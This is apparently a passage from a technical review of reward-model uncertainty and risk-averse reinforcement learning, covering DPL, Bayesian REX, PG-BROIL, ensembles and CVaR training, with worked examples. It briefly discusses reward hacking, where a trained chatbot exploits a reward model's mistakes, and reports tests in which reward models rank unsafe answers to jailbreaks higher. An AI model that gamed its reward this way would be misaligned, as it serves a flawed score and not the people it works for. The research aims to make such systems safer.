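The first test of DPL used a hidden coin flip. The options are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's value equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, the value is either double the number or zero, depending on the coin. The average value always equals the number, but the Borda count halves at 0.8, from about 0.9 to 0.45. As a result, options 0.4 and 0.9 have the same Borda count. The ordinary reward model closely followed the Borda count, while DPL correctly gave the options above 0.8 wide distributions.

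The example also shows a flaw in the DPL loss, which draws the two values in a comparison independently even though one hidden context affects both. Between options 0.85 and 0.95, 0.95 wins on heads, and the two tie on tails because both are worth nothing. Counting a tie as half a win, the true win rate of 0.95 is 75%, but independent draws from the correct distributions predict only 62.5%. Training has to distort the distributions to fit the answers better. Some variation also has no effect on the data, since a strict judge who marks every option down by the same amount makes the same choices as a lenient one.

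### DPL on helpful and harmless answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues then used Anthropic's dataset of chatbot answers. Judges had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The reward models could originally predict the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, which made the hidden context stronger. GPT-3.5's labels matched the human labels 63% of the time when it applied the original criterion.

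The reward models were versions of Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023. One test used 187 pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe answer and one unsafe answer. Another test measured how often the models agreed with human judges about which answer was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Score | Unsafe answer ranked higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
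|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | single number | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | single number | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | single number | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | both | mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | both | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | both | mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | both | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

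For a normal distribution, the 0.01 quantile is $\mu - 2.33\sigma$, so using it lowers the scores of answers on which the two criteria clash. Scoring by this quantile instead of the mean cut the categorical model's errors from 60 pairs to 25 without changing its helpfulness accuracy. But the standard model made only 47 errors, so part of the gain just reversed the increase in errors from switching to DPL. The researchers did not train a chatbot on any of these scores. Training pushes a chatbot toward answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes, and a test on 187 ready-made pairs cannot measure that effect.

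The $r^2$ values fell when the criteria were mixed. For the mean-and-variance model, they were 0.89 with helpfulness labels, 0.77 with harmlessness labels and 0.53 with both. For the categorical model, they were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively. A value of 0.53 can therefore result from labels for one criterion or both, depending on the version of DPL, so a single $r^2$ is hard to interpret without a comparison.

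A low quantile also depends on where each student's zero point is set, which comparisons do not determine. In the Pell Grant example, leaving the grant out was worth 0 to everyone, and mentioning it was worth +10 to low-income students and −1 to the others. The worst case for mentioning it is −1, so a cautious chatbot leaves it out. If each student's preferred answer is instead set to 0, leaving the grant out is worth −10 to low-income students and mentioning it is still worth −1 to the others, so the cautious chatbot mentions it. Students make the same choices under both descriptions, so risk aversion alone does not solve the problem in this example.

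### A written reward as evidence

Even a single, perfectly consistent person leaves an agent uncertain about the reward function, because many functions fit the same evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies this problem for rewards that a designer writes by hand. In its example, a designer tests a robot on maps with dirt and grass and writes a reward that works well there. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps, so the written reward is no evidence that lava is safe.

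They represent the reward of a trajectory as $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ counts features such as steps on grass and $w$ gives each feature a weight. If $w^*$ is what the designer really wants, the chance of writing the weights $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^*\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ holds the average feature counts that $\tilde w$ produces in the training environment and $\beta$ expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over $w^*$. With no lava on the training map, the evidence cannot narrow the weight on lava.

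Maximising the average reward would waste this distribution, since the average of several reward functions is just another reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample a set of weights and plan for the worst case. They can pick the worst sample once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step:

$$\max_\xi\,\min_i\, w_i\cdot\phi(\xi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\xi \sum_t \min_i\, w_i\cdot\phi(s_t).$$

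Suppose a path crosses two unfamiliar types of ground. One sample gives them rewards of −10 and 5, and another gives them 5 and −10. The worst case for the whole path is −5, whereas taking the worst case at each step gives −20. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, but it avoided lava more reliably in their tests. It can use a different sample to penalise each type of ground, while the whole-path version needs a single sample that penalises all of them.

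Both versions run into the zero-point problem. The researchers address it by measuring each sampled reward against a reference. They tried three references: the starting state, the robot's typical behaviour in the training environment, and the range of other available trajectories. Typical training behaviour worked best, probably because a similar route usually existed on the test maps. They expect the best reference to vary between situations.

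Robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even without a lava sensor. These robots did worse when they saw terrain only through a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target squares, because some lava then looked like a target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

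### Sampling reward functions from comparisons

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) infers a distribution over reward functions from comparisons. Its method, Bayesian REX, first trains a neural network that summarises each state of an Atari game in 64 features $\phi(s)$. It then freezes the network and treats only the final weights $w$ as unknown, so the reward is $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$.

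The posterior distribution of $w$ combines a prior with the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choices. Bayesian REX samples from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, the algorithm changes the weights slightly at random and checks how well the new ones explain the choices. It always accepts a better fit and sometimes accepts a worse one, at a rate that makes the visited weights eventually follow the posterior. Each check takes little compute because the features of each trajectory are summed only once. With 66 comparisons, drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. Earlier Bayesian methods had to train a new agent for each sample, which took more than ten hours for these games.

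The same trick makes it easy to evaluate a policy, because its average return under any sampled reward function is $w\cdot\Phi_\pi$, where $\Phi_\pi$ is the policy's average features. Brown and colleagues report the mean and the 5th percentile of these returns. The percentile reflects only uncertainty about the reward, since $\Phi_\pi$ already averages over the game's randomness.

| Game | Policy | Predicted mean | 5th percentile | Actual score |
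|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | partly trained player | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Seaquest | partly trained player | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |
| Breakout | player trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout | does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, an agent that does nothing survives for almost 100,000 steps, so a small positive reward per step adds up to a high mean. The percentile reveals the mistake, because some plausible reward functions give those steps a slightly negative reward. In Seaquest, the percentile fails by a wide margin to reveal the same mistake. In Breakout, the excellent player looks far riskier than the idle one by this measure, because the best demonstration had scored only 32 and the data didn't show whether hitting the higher bricks was good.

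A few more rankings fixed both failures. After Brown and colleagues ranked one game from each Breakout policy against the demonstrations, the good player's 5th percentile rose to 289.1 and the idle player's fell to −13.5. In Seaquest, ranking one stretch of idle play was enough. A low percentile in Bayesian REX is therefore more useful as a reason to ask people for another comparison than as a judgment of the policy, but an offline agent cannot request new comparisons.

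### Training against the worst reward functions

Bayesian REX estimates risk but leaves open how an agent should act on it. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (2020)* proposed a mixture of average and worst-case performance:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_R\big[V(\pi,R)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V(\pi,R)\big].$$

Here $V(\pi,R)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R$. A strict minimum tends to fall as the algorithm samples more reward functions, but with CVaR the degree of caution does not depend on the sample size. The original method works only in small environments with known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movement and unknown dynamics with an algorithm called PG-BROIL.

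PG-BROIL runs the current policy and scores the same trajectories under every sampled reward function. It then updates the policy, giving extra weight to the functions under which the policy does worst. With $\lambda=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.05$, a function in the worst 5% gets a weight of $0.8+0.2/0.05=4.8$, and the others get 0.8. (Javed and colleagues write this $\alpha$ as 0.95.) Scoring under every function takes more computation but needs no additional experience.

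One of their tests has grey ground of uncertain value. Each step on it is worth −500 or −40 with probability 0.05 each, 0 with probability 0.2, 40 with probability 0.3 and 50 with probability 0.4. (The printed formula subtracts these amounts, but grey ground is described as favourable on average, which requires adding them.) The average is +5 per step, so a risk-neutral robot drives straight across. As $\lambda$ falls, the robot takes longer detours. But at $\lambda=0$, training became unstable and gave a worse mean and CVaR than at $\lambda=0.2$.

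The value of grey ground is unknown but the same at every step, so a ten-step crossing lowers the total reward by 5,000 in the worst case. Independent errors would largely cancel out. Over a hundred steps, a shared error makes the spread of the total ten times as large as independent errors of the same size would. A model that adds independent noise at each step therefore understates the risk of being wrong about a whole type of terrain.

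Javed and colleagues also learned their reward functions from comparisons, using Bayesian REX. In TrashBot, a simulated robot must collect rubbish without entering grey borders, and it learns from only three comparisons. In Reacher, a robot arm must reach a target, and none of the five comparisons shows the arm entering an uncertain region that sometimes lies in the way.

| Method | What it maximises | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps in uncertain region | Reacher: steps at target |
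|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PbRL | best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX | average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | mean and CVaR | **8.4** | **0.1** | **1.7** | **102.0** |

In TrashBot, risk aversion made the robot better at its task. The best-fitting reward gave a small bonus for white ground, so the PbRL robot could earn reward by staying there. Many of the sampled reward functions penalised white ground, so the PG-BROIL robot sought out rubbish instead. In Reacher, the comparisons were consistent with any weight between −1 and 1 on the uncertain region. Both the best-fitting and the average reward happened to be positive there, so agents that maximised either one entered the region.

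Risk-Averse Imitation Learning, also tested in TrashBot, applies CVaR to randomness in the trajectories under a single reward function, which does not help much when that function is wrong. It collected 1.1 pieces of rubbish and spent 2.2 steps in grey.

These results have limits. The TrashBot figures for PG-BROIL use the best of several values of $\lambda$. The Reacher test had only three training runs, with standard deviations of 60 to 70 steps, so the difference between PG-BROIL and Bayesian REX in steps at the target is uninformative. The reward functions had only two or three hand-chosen features, which included the dangerous region. If an agent's features do not distinguish that region from others, the agent cannot be uncertain about that region's reward separately.

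### Ensembles of reward models

Training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree is simpler than sampling from a posterior. The models start from different random weights and are trained on the same set of comparisons, often with a different subset for each. This works with any network, but a handful of models gives little information about rare outcomes. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, if rewards are normally distributed, a variance estimate from five models has a typical error of 71%. If the five models are weighted equally, the CVaR at 0.05 is the lowest of their five predicted rewards.

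Disagreement can also come from an arbitrary zero point. If two reward models agree on every difference in reward but one scores everything 5 points higher, they predict the same choices but still appear to disagree. *RewardUQ* therefore penalises rewards far from zero during training. It also keeps each ensemble member close to its own random starting weights so that the members remain different.

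Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with an ensemble of five networks. In Beam Rider, the ensemble gave a strong player a worse 5th percentile than a weak one (−304.0 against −119.5). But the ensemble gave the idle policy the lowest mean in all five games, including Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had failed. This success was partly luck. The ensemble also rated good players below a very weak one in Seaquest and Breakout, which suggests it penalised long games whatever happened in them.

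Brown and colleagues also tried dropout, which can stand in for a large ensemble. Dropout failed to detect the idle policy in three games, and in Breakout it gave that policy a 5th percentile of 3,912. They cite theoretical work showing that the spread from dropout need not shrink as data accumulate. The same concern applies to UA-PbRL, whose reward network uses dropout.

Reward models in an ensemble can also share failure modes, as Eisenstein and co-authors found in earlier work cited by Hahami and colleagues. If all the models learn to favor longer answers, their scores will agree and the ensemble will appear confident despite the error.

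### Bayesian last layers and calibration

Many recent methods keep one reward model and put a distribution on its last layer only. This is close to Bayesian REX, but a formula replaces the sampling. The *Laplace approximation* fits a normal distribution around the best weights, using the curvature of the loss there. If $d_i$ is the difference in features between the two items in comparison $i$ and $m_i$ is the predicted difference in reward, the covariance of the weights is $H^{-1}$, with

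$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i s(m_i)\,[1-s(m_i)]\; d_i d_i^{\top}, \qquad s(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

and the standard deviation of the reward for an item with features $z$ is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$. (In this formula, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior.)

A comparison reduces uncertainty only about the weights of features in which its two items differ. The reduction is largest when the model is unsure which item will win. If the items differ by one unit in a single feature, the comparison adds 0.25 to the precision (inverse variance) of that feature's weight at even odds, and 0.0475 when the model already predicts the winner with 95% confidence. With $\lambda=1$, a hundred such comparisons at close to even odds reduce the weight's standard deviation from 1 to about 0.2. The standard deviation stays at 1 for the weight of a feature that never differs.

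*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference (2025)* applies the approximation to an already trained reward model whose last layer has about 512 parameters, and uses the result to choose which comparisons to request. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models (2026)* instead infers a distribution over the reward from a few examples supplied while the model is in use.

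*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2026)* replaces the distribution with a set of last-layer weights within a fixed distance of the fitted ones. It checks whether any weights in the set would give an above-average answer a below-average reward. If an answer's reward is 1 above average and its features are a distance of 2 from the average features, any change in the weights smaller than 0.5 leaves it above average. A fixed distance treats every direction as equally uncertain, whereas the Laplace approximation allows larger changes in directions that the comparisons have not covered.

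*RewardUQ* compared a Bayesian last layer with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, on language models with up to 32 billion parameters. The Bayesian last layer ranked highest in most settings but fell behind an ensemble of small output networks after training on one popular dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that freeze the language model did well when it had already been trained to judge answers, but adjusting all the layers worked better when starting from a general-purpose model. The benefits of model size also levelled off, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models.

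All four methods looked well calibrated: their predicted win rates roughly matched the observed ones. The check on the uncertainty bounds penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so a model that always put the chance of winning between 0 and 100% would get a perfect score. *RewardUQ* therefore also scores models higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident mistakes. It did not test whether the estimates improve an agent trained on them.

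Its version of the Bayesian last layer also drops the factor $s(m_i)[1-s(m_i)]$ to save computation, so each comparison counts at least four times as much as it should. Where data are plentiful, this makes the standard deviation at most half its proper size. Scaling all the intervals by a common factor can widen them again, but the comparisons are still not weighted by how informative they are.

### What a cautious agent avoids under each method

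A Bayesian method that assumes one true reward function can hide disagreement between people. Its distribution narrows to the same Borda ranking that an ordinary reward model learns if it has sufficiently rich features and unlimited comparisons from a divided public. The distribution then shows no risk in an option that a large minority hates. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling (2026)* tries to represent ambiguity in people's preferences with one random variable and uncertainty about the last-layer weights with another.

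| Method | What the distribution covers | Does unlimited data narrow it? | What a risk-averse agent avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA-PbRL (as intended) | possible rewards of a rarely compared behaviour | yes, if people compare that behaviour | rarely compared behaviour, good or bad |
| DPL | values across judges, criteria and random errors | no | options that some judges or criteria mark down |
| Inverse Reward Design | reward functions that fit the designer's written reward | only for features that vary in the training environment | features that the designer never tested |
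| Bayesian REX, PG-BROIL and Bayesian last layers | reward functions that fit the comparisons | yes, for features in which the compared items differ | policies that do badly under a plausible reward function |
| Ensembles | predictions of several models fitted to similar data | usually, though all members may share an error | behaviour on which the models disagree |

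## How is a policy trained to avoid what the reward model is unsure about?

To choose between two routes, an agent has to know how the uncertainty in each step's reward adds up along each route, together with uncertainty about what else might happen. UA-PbRL learns this in a second stage. The reward model supplies a random reward for each step in the dataset, and a network called a critic learns the distribution of the return that follows. The policy then chooses actions based on the low end of that distribution. Much of this stage comes from Conservative Offline Distributional Actor-Critic (CODAC), an algorithm that Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani designed in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) for datasets that already contain rewards.

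### A critic that predicts quantiles

An ordinary critic learns the average return that follows each state and action. A distributional critic learns the whole distribution $Z(s,a)$ of that return. Both use the fact that the return from now on equals the reward of this step plus the discounted return from the next state. For distributions, this reads

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma Z(s',a'),$$

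where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and the symbol means that both sides have the same distribution. For a fixed policy, applying the rule repeatedly leads to the true distribution from any starting guess, because each application shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. In UA-PbRL, $r$ is a draw from the reward model.

The critic represents $Z$ by 32 quantiles $\theta_u(s,a)$ and learns each one with an asymmetric loss. At level $u$, the loss is $u$ times the error when the estimate is too low and $1-u$ times the error when it is too high. For example, the short route across the yard returns −50 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. For $u=0.05$, an estimate of −50 has an average loss of 0.9 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.7, and an estimate of 10 has an average loss of 0.1 × 0.95 × 60 = 5.7, so the estimate moves to −50. For $u=0.5$, the losses are 27 and 3, so the estimate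 moves to 10.

UA-PbRL and CODAC use a smoothed version, the quantile Huber loss. If $\delta$ is the target minus the estimate,

$$\rho_u(\delta)=\big|u-\mathbb 1(\delta<0)\big|\times\begin{cases}\delta^2/(2\kappa) & \text{if } |\delta|\le\kappa,\\ |\delta|-\kappa/2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Xu and colleagues set $\kappa=1$ in their maze and robot tasks, which makes the result depend on the scale of the rewards. For errors smaller than $\kappa$, the loss is an asymmetric squared error, and minimizing it does not give a quantile. For a normal distribution much narrower than $\kappa$, the estimate at level 0.1 is 0.86 standard deviations below the mean, while the true quantile is 1.28 below. Learned rewards have no natural unit, and in UA-PbRL's grid worlds their spread in the risky regions was about 0.08 per step. If the draws are independent and the discount factor is 0.99, the return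 over an endless run has a standard deviation of only 0.57. With rewards on this scale, the critic would underestimate how bad the tail is.

### Marking down actions that are missing from the data

An offline critic has to estimate the returns of actions that are not in its data. The policy is trained to choose the actions with the highest estimates, so it tends to favor actions whose returns are overestimated, even if the errors are random and average zero. An online agent would try those actions and correct the estimates, but offline the errors can grow without limit. In a test by Ma and colleagues with a simulated walking robot, an earlier risk-averse method that relied on imitating the data predicted an average return of about 770,000 when the actual average was 118.

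CODAC therefore adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_u\Big[\mathbb E_{s}\log\sum_a e^{\theta_u(s,a)}-\mathbb E_{(s,a)}\,\theta_u(s,a)\Big],$$

where the states and actions outside the sum come from the dataset. The logarithm is close to the highest estimate among all actions. Suppose two actions have estimates of 10 and 3. If the data contain the first action, the bracket is about 0.001. If they contain only the second, it is 7, and training pushes the estimate of 10 down. When Ma and colleagues removed the penalty, CODAC's scores on three robot datasets fell from between 94 and 112 to between 6 and 26.

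In a simplified setting with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty provably makes every estimated quantile a lower bound on the true one, with high probability. The estimated mean and CVaR are then lower bounds too. The proof assumes that the data contain every action in every state they cover, and it needs a larger $\lambda$ when some actions are scarce. It covers a version in which each update shifts all quantiles of an action by the same amount, so the distribution moves without becoming wider.

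The penalty depends on how often an action occurs in a state relative to other actions, not on how well the preference data cover it. An action taken on the only recorded visit to a state therefore counts as fully covered, even if no one has compared a trajectory that contains it. The lower bound also applies only to returns calculated from the rewards supplied to the critic. In UA-PbRL, those rewards come from the reward model, so the bound offers no protection if the model gives a dangerous region too high a reward.

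Penalising the whole distribution is mainly useful when the objective depends on the tail. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) tested CODAC's penalty on job scheduling, where the goal was a short average completion time. The penalty did no better than one on the mean alone, and its strongest setting made the schedules much worse and training much less stable.

### Why the best CVaR at each step can miss the best policy

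Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that using the quantiles to pick the action with the highest CVaR in every state can miss the policy with the highest CVaR. Their counterexample works with the following numbers at level 0.4. An agent first faces a coin toss. On heads, it receives 1 and the episode ends. On tails, it receives nothing yet and chooses between a sure 0.1 and a second toss for 1 or 0.

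After tails, the worst 40% of outcomes of a second toss are all 0, so the toss has a CVaR of 0 and the agent takes the 0.1. Its total return is then 1 or 0.1 with equal probability, which has a CVaR of 0.1. If it had tossed again after tails, the total return would have been 0 with probability 0.25 and 1 with probability 0.75. The worst 40% of outcomes would have been 25% zeros and 15% ones, as shares of all outcomes, so the CVaR would have been 0.15/0.4 = 0.375.

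The rule is too cautious here because it applies the 40% again after tails. Tails comes up half the time, so the worst 40% of the outcomes that follow it are only the worst 20% of all episodes.

Lim and Malik also measured the effect in a small task with three successive decisions, each between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a steadier one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Over all three decisions, the higher-mean reward is better at CVaR levels above about 0.63, but for the last decision alone it is better only above about 0.8, so the step-by-step rule is too cautious between those levels. In the Atari game Asterix, at a level of 0.25, the step-by-step rule even gave a lower CVaR than training on the mean.

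### A running threshold

The remedy starts from another way of writing CVaR, which Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_b\Big\{b-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(b-R)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $(x)^+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise, so $(b-R)^+$ is the amount by which the return falls short of a threshold $b$. The best $b$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the return. Once $b$ is fixed, maximising CVaR means minimising the expected shortfall, an ordinary average that an agent can plan for step by step. It only has to remember how much of the threshold is left. After a reward $r$, the threshold becomes

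$$b'=\frac{b-r}{\gamma},$$

where dividing by $\gamma$ expresses it in the units of the remaining return. Bäuerle and Ott (2011) proved, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, that the current state and this threshold contain everything the agent needs to know about the past.

In the coin example, the right threshold is 1, and it stays 1 after tails. Tossing again has an expected shortfall of 0.5, compared with 0.9 for taking the sure 0.1, so the agent correctly tosses.

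The starting threshold and the policy depend on each other, so Xu and colleagues compute the quantile for the current policy, improve the policy for that threshold, and repeat. They write that this converges to the best static-CVaR policy and cite Bäuerle and Ott. However, Bäuerle and Ott's theorem relies on a search over all starting thresholds, and alternating between the two steps can get stuck. Suppose action A returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, action B always returns 3, and the CVaR level is 0.5. If the agent starts with A, the threshold is 0. Neither action ever returns less than 0, so the agent has no reason to switch to B, even though B's CVaR is 3 and A's is 0. If B had a 1% chance of returning −1, the agent would strictly prefer A at this threshold, even though B's CVaR would still be 2.92.

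### Gambling after bad luck

The same two actions show how the threshold changes an agent's behaviour during an episode. Without discounting, the expected shortfalls are as follows.

| Threshold | A (0 or 10) | B (always 3) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | either |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | B |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | either |
| 12 | 7 | 9 | A |

An agent with a threshold of 3 takes the safe option. If it then loses 9, the threshold rises to 12 and it gambles. When the threshold is above 10, even A's good outcome falls short of it, so the expected shortfall is the threshold minus the average return, and the agent minimises it by maximising the average. The robot in the yard does the same. At a threshold of 3, the short route has an expected shortfall of 5.3 and the long route has none. At a threshold of 12, the short route's expected shortfall is 8 and the long route's is 9, so the robot takes the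 short route over the loose ground.

Lim and Malik write that an agent can take more risk after collecting large rewards, "and vice versa". After large gains, risk stops mattering because no outcome falls below the threshold. But the example shows that the agent can also take more risk after losses. It never prefers a gamble to a sure return that is at least as high as the gamble's average, but designers who ask for a risk-averse robot may not expect it to become risk-neutral after an accident.

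### Static and nested CVaR

So far, CVaR has meant the average over the worst complete episodes. Researchers call this *static* CVaR. *Nested* CVaR instead applies the measure again at every step:

$$D(s,a)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[r+\gamma D(s',a')\big].$$

Nested CVaR has its own step-by-step equation and needs no threshold, but its value is hard to interpret. In the earlier example of two coin tosses, now with no choice after tails, the second toss has a CVaR of 0 at level 0.4. The first toss therefore leads to a value of 0 or 1, which again has a CVaR of 0. An agent that uses nested CVaR would therefore prefer a sure 0.1 to playing the game, even though the game's static CVaR is 0.375.

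Nested CVaR can also be too optimistic. Suppose a fair coin toss decides between a sure return of 1 and a gamble that returns 0 with probability 0.2 and 2 otherwise. At level 0.4, the gamble has a CVaR of 1, so both branches are worth 1 and the nested value is 1. The static CVaR is only 0.75, because the worst 40% of episodes consist of the 10% that return 0 and another 30% that return 1.

The step-by-step rule optimises neither static nor nested CVaR. Unlike nested CVaR, it uses the distribution of the whole remaining return. But it doesn't account for what happened earlier, which optimising static CVaR requires.

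Xu and colleagues say they chose CVaR partly for its "time consistency", meaning that a plan that is best at the start remains best later. This is wrong for static CVaR at a fixed level. In the coin example, the best plan is to toss again after tails, but an agent that recomputes the CVaR after tails prefers the sure 0.1. Lim and Malik call static CVaR time-inconsistent, Bäuerle and Ott give another counterexample, and *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) attributes time consistency to nested CVaR. Bäuerle and Ott do offer a time-consistent reading of static CVaR, in which the agent keeps its threshold and updates it instead of returning to the original level. UA-PbRL's policy rule follows that reading, so the claim of time consistency can be defended for the rule but not for static CVaR itself.

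The same passage in the UA-PbRL paper defines CVaR as the highest average that any permitted reweighting of the trajectories can give. For rewards, it should be the lowest, as in Ni and Lai's definition. Under the printed formula, the short route would score 10, the average of its best tenth, instead of −50. The paper's policy rule uses the correct, lower tail.

### The rule in UA-PbRL

UA-PbRL picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall according to the critic's quantiles:

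$$\pi(s')=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb E_u\big[-(b'-\theta_u(s',a))^+\big].$$

This is Lim and Malik's method, which saves work by keeping one return distribution for each state and action, regardless of the threshold. In general, the distribution should depend on the threshold, because the threshold affects what the agent does later. Lim and Malik justify the shortcut only for problems where at least one optimal policy doesn't depend on the past, and even then they leave open whether learning converges. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) raises the same objection and adds that the threshold comes from the learned distribution, so errors in the critic also distort the threshold.

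UA-PbRL's published algorithm also writes the policy as a function of the state alone. A policy network without the threshold among its inputs has to act the same at 3 and at 12, whereas the rule calls for B in one case and A in the other. (The released code may treat this differently.)

Preference-based learning adds a difficulty that Lim and Malik did not face: a deployed agent receives no rewards to subtract from the threshold. It has to subtract estimates instead, as Ni and Lai's agent does using a reward function that it fixes for the whole episode. If the agent subtracts random draws from a reward distribution, a low draw raises the threshold just as a real loss would, even though nothing bad has happened. The agent could then start to gamble because of noise in its reward model.

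### Recent ways to train for CVaR

A low CVaR level leaves few quantiles to learn from. At a level of 0.1, the tail contains only about three of 32 evenly spaced quantiles. Ma and colleagues found that training for CVaR could be unstable, and suspected that the high variance of the estimates was the cause. On one walking-robot dataset, CODAC reached a CVaR of 902 when trained for CVaR, compared with 1,159 when trained for the mean.

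Methods that adjust a policy directly from sampled trajectories waste even more data. At a CVaR level of 0.1, they use only the worst ten of a hundred trajectories and discard the successes, from which the agent might have learned how to avoid the failures. CVaR is the average of the quantiles below the chosen level, and quantiles have a step-by-step equation that lets the agent learn from all the data. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) therefore adds a term for these quantiles to the usual objective. In tests where the researchers could verify risk-averse behaviour, this method learned substantially faster than the usual one.

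The threshold method has a similar weakness, because in its original form the only reward is the final shortfall. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, show that this can make learning fail altogether. If the value estimates stay within fixed bounds, as they do in most practical methods, Bäuerle and Ott's update for endless tasks leads to a value of zero everywhere. The new method instead rewards each step by how much it reduces the remaining gap:

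$$\tilde r=\max(b,0)-\max(b-r,0).$$

A reward of 3 counts in full when the threshold is 12, but a reward of 10 counts as 2 when the threshold is 2, because anything beyond the threshold does not affect the tail. Without discounting, this capped reward equals the step reward in Mead and colleagues' return capping. Muni and colleagues prove that their update converges to the right values. The update also solves for a grid of starting thresholds in one run, which avoids the problem with alternating between threshold and policy. The proofs and algorithms cover problems with known rewards, and no one has yet combined the method with a learned reward distribution.

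Other work tried to avoid the threshold by passing an adjusted risk level from step to step. Muni and colleagues report that this approach fails to recover the best policy, as shown in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) and other papers.

### Independent and shared reward errors

All these methods take the distribution of returns as given. In UA-PbRL, that distribution depends on how the reward errors at different steps combine. The reward model draws each step's reward separately, so a standard deviation of 0.08 per step gives a 100-step total a standard deviation of 0.08 × √100 = 0.8. If the steps shared one error, such as a mistake about a whole type of ground, the standard deviation would be 0.08 × 100 = 8. For a normal distribution, the CVaR at 0.1 lies 1.755 standard deviations below the mean, so the agent deducts 1.4 for the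 uncertainty when it should deduct 14 if the error is shared.

Whether an agent treats reward errors as independent across steps or shared can change the route it chooses. In one of UA-PbRL's grid worlds, the learned reward per step is close to 0 on the risky route, with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and about −0.05 on the safe route, with almost no spread. Suppose the risky route takes ten steps and the safe one twelve. At a level of 0.1, the safe route has a CVaR of −0.6, while the risky route has a CVaR of −0.44 if the errors are independent and −1.4 if they are shared. Only an agent that treats the errors as shared therefore takes the safe route. Xu and colleagues report that their agent avoids the risky area. If it used a level of 0.1, something other than independent reward noise probably contributed, such as the random moves in that area or the conservative penalty.

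Giving all steps of a trajectory the same noise would not be enough to fix this. The critic learns from one step at a time and adds the sampled reward to a randomly chosen quantile of the next state's return. A low reward is as likely to be added to a high quantile as to a low one, so the correlation between steps is lost. To preserve it, the agent would have to keep one sampled reward function for the whole episode, for example by training a separate critic for each sampled function. PG-BROIL avoids the problem by scoring entire trajectories under each sampled function.

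### Reward uncertainty and chance in one distribution

The critic's distribution also combines three sources of randomness in a return, which Ma and colleagues list as the reward, the movement from state to state, and the policy's own choices. The agent therefore cannot use a wide distribution to distinguish a dangerous region from one where people have rarely compared trajectories.

The larger source of spread also makes the smaller one hard to detect. On the short route across the yard, chance alone gives the return a standard deviation of 18. Adding an independent reward error of 0.8 raises it to 18.02, and adding a shared error of 8 raises it to 19.7. An agent that avoids this route would avoid it even if the reward were known perfectly. To test whether uncertain rewards change an agent's behaviour, researchers would have to vary the number of comparisons while keeping the ground the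 same.

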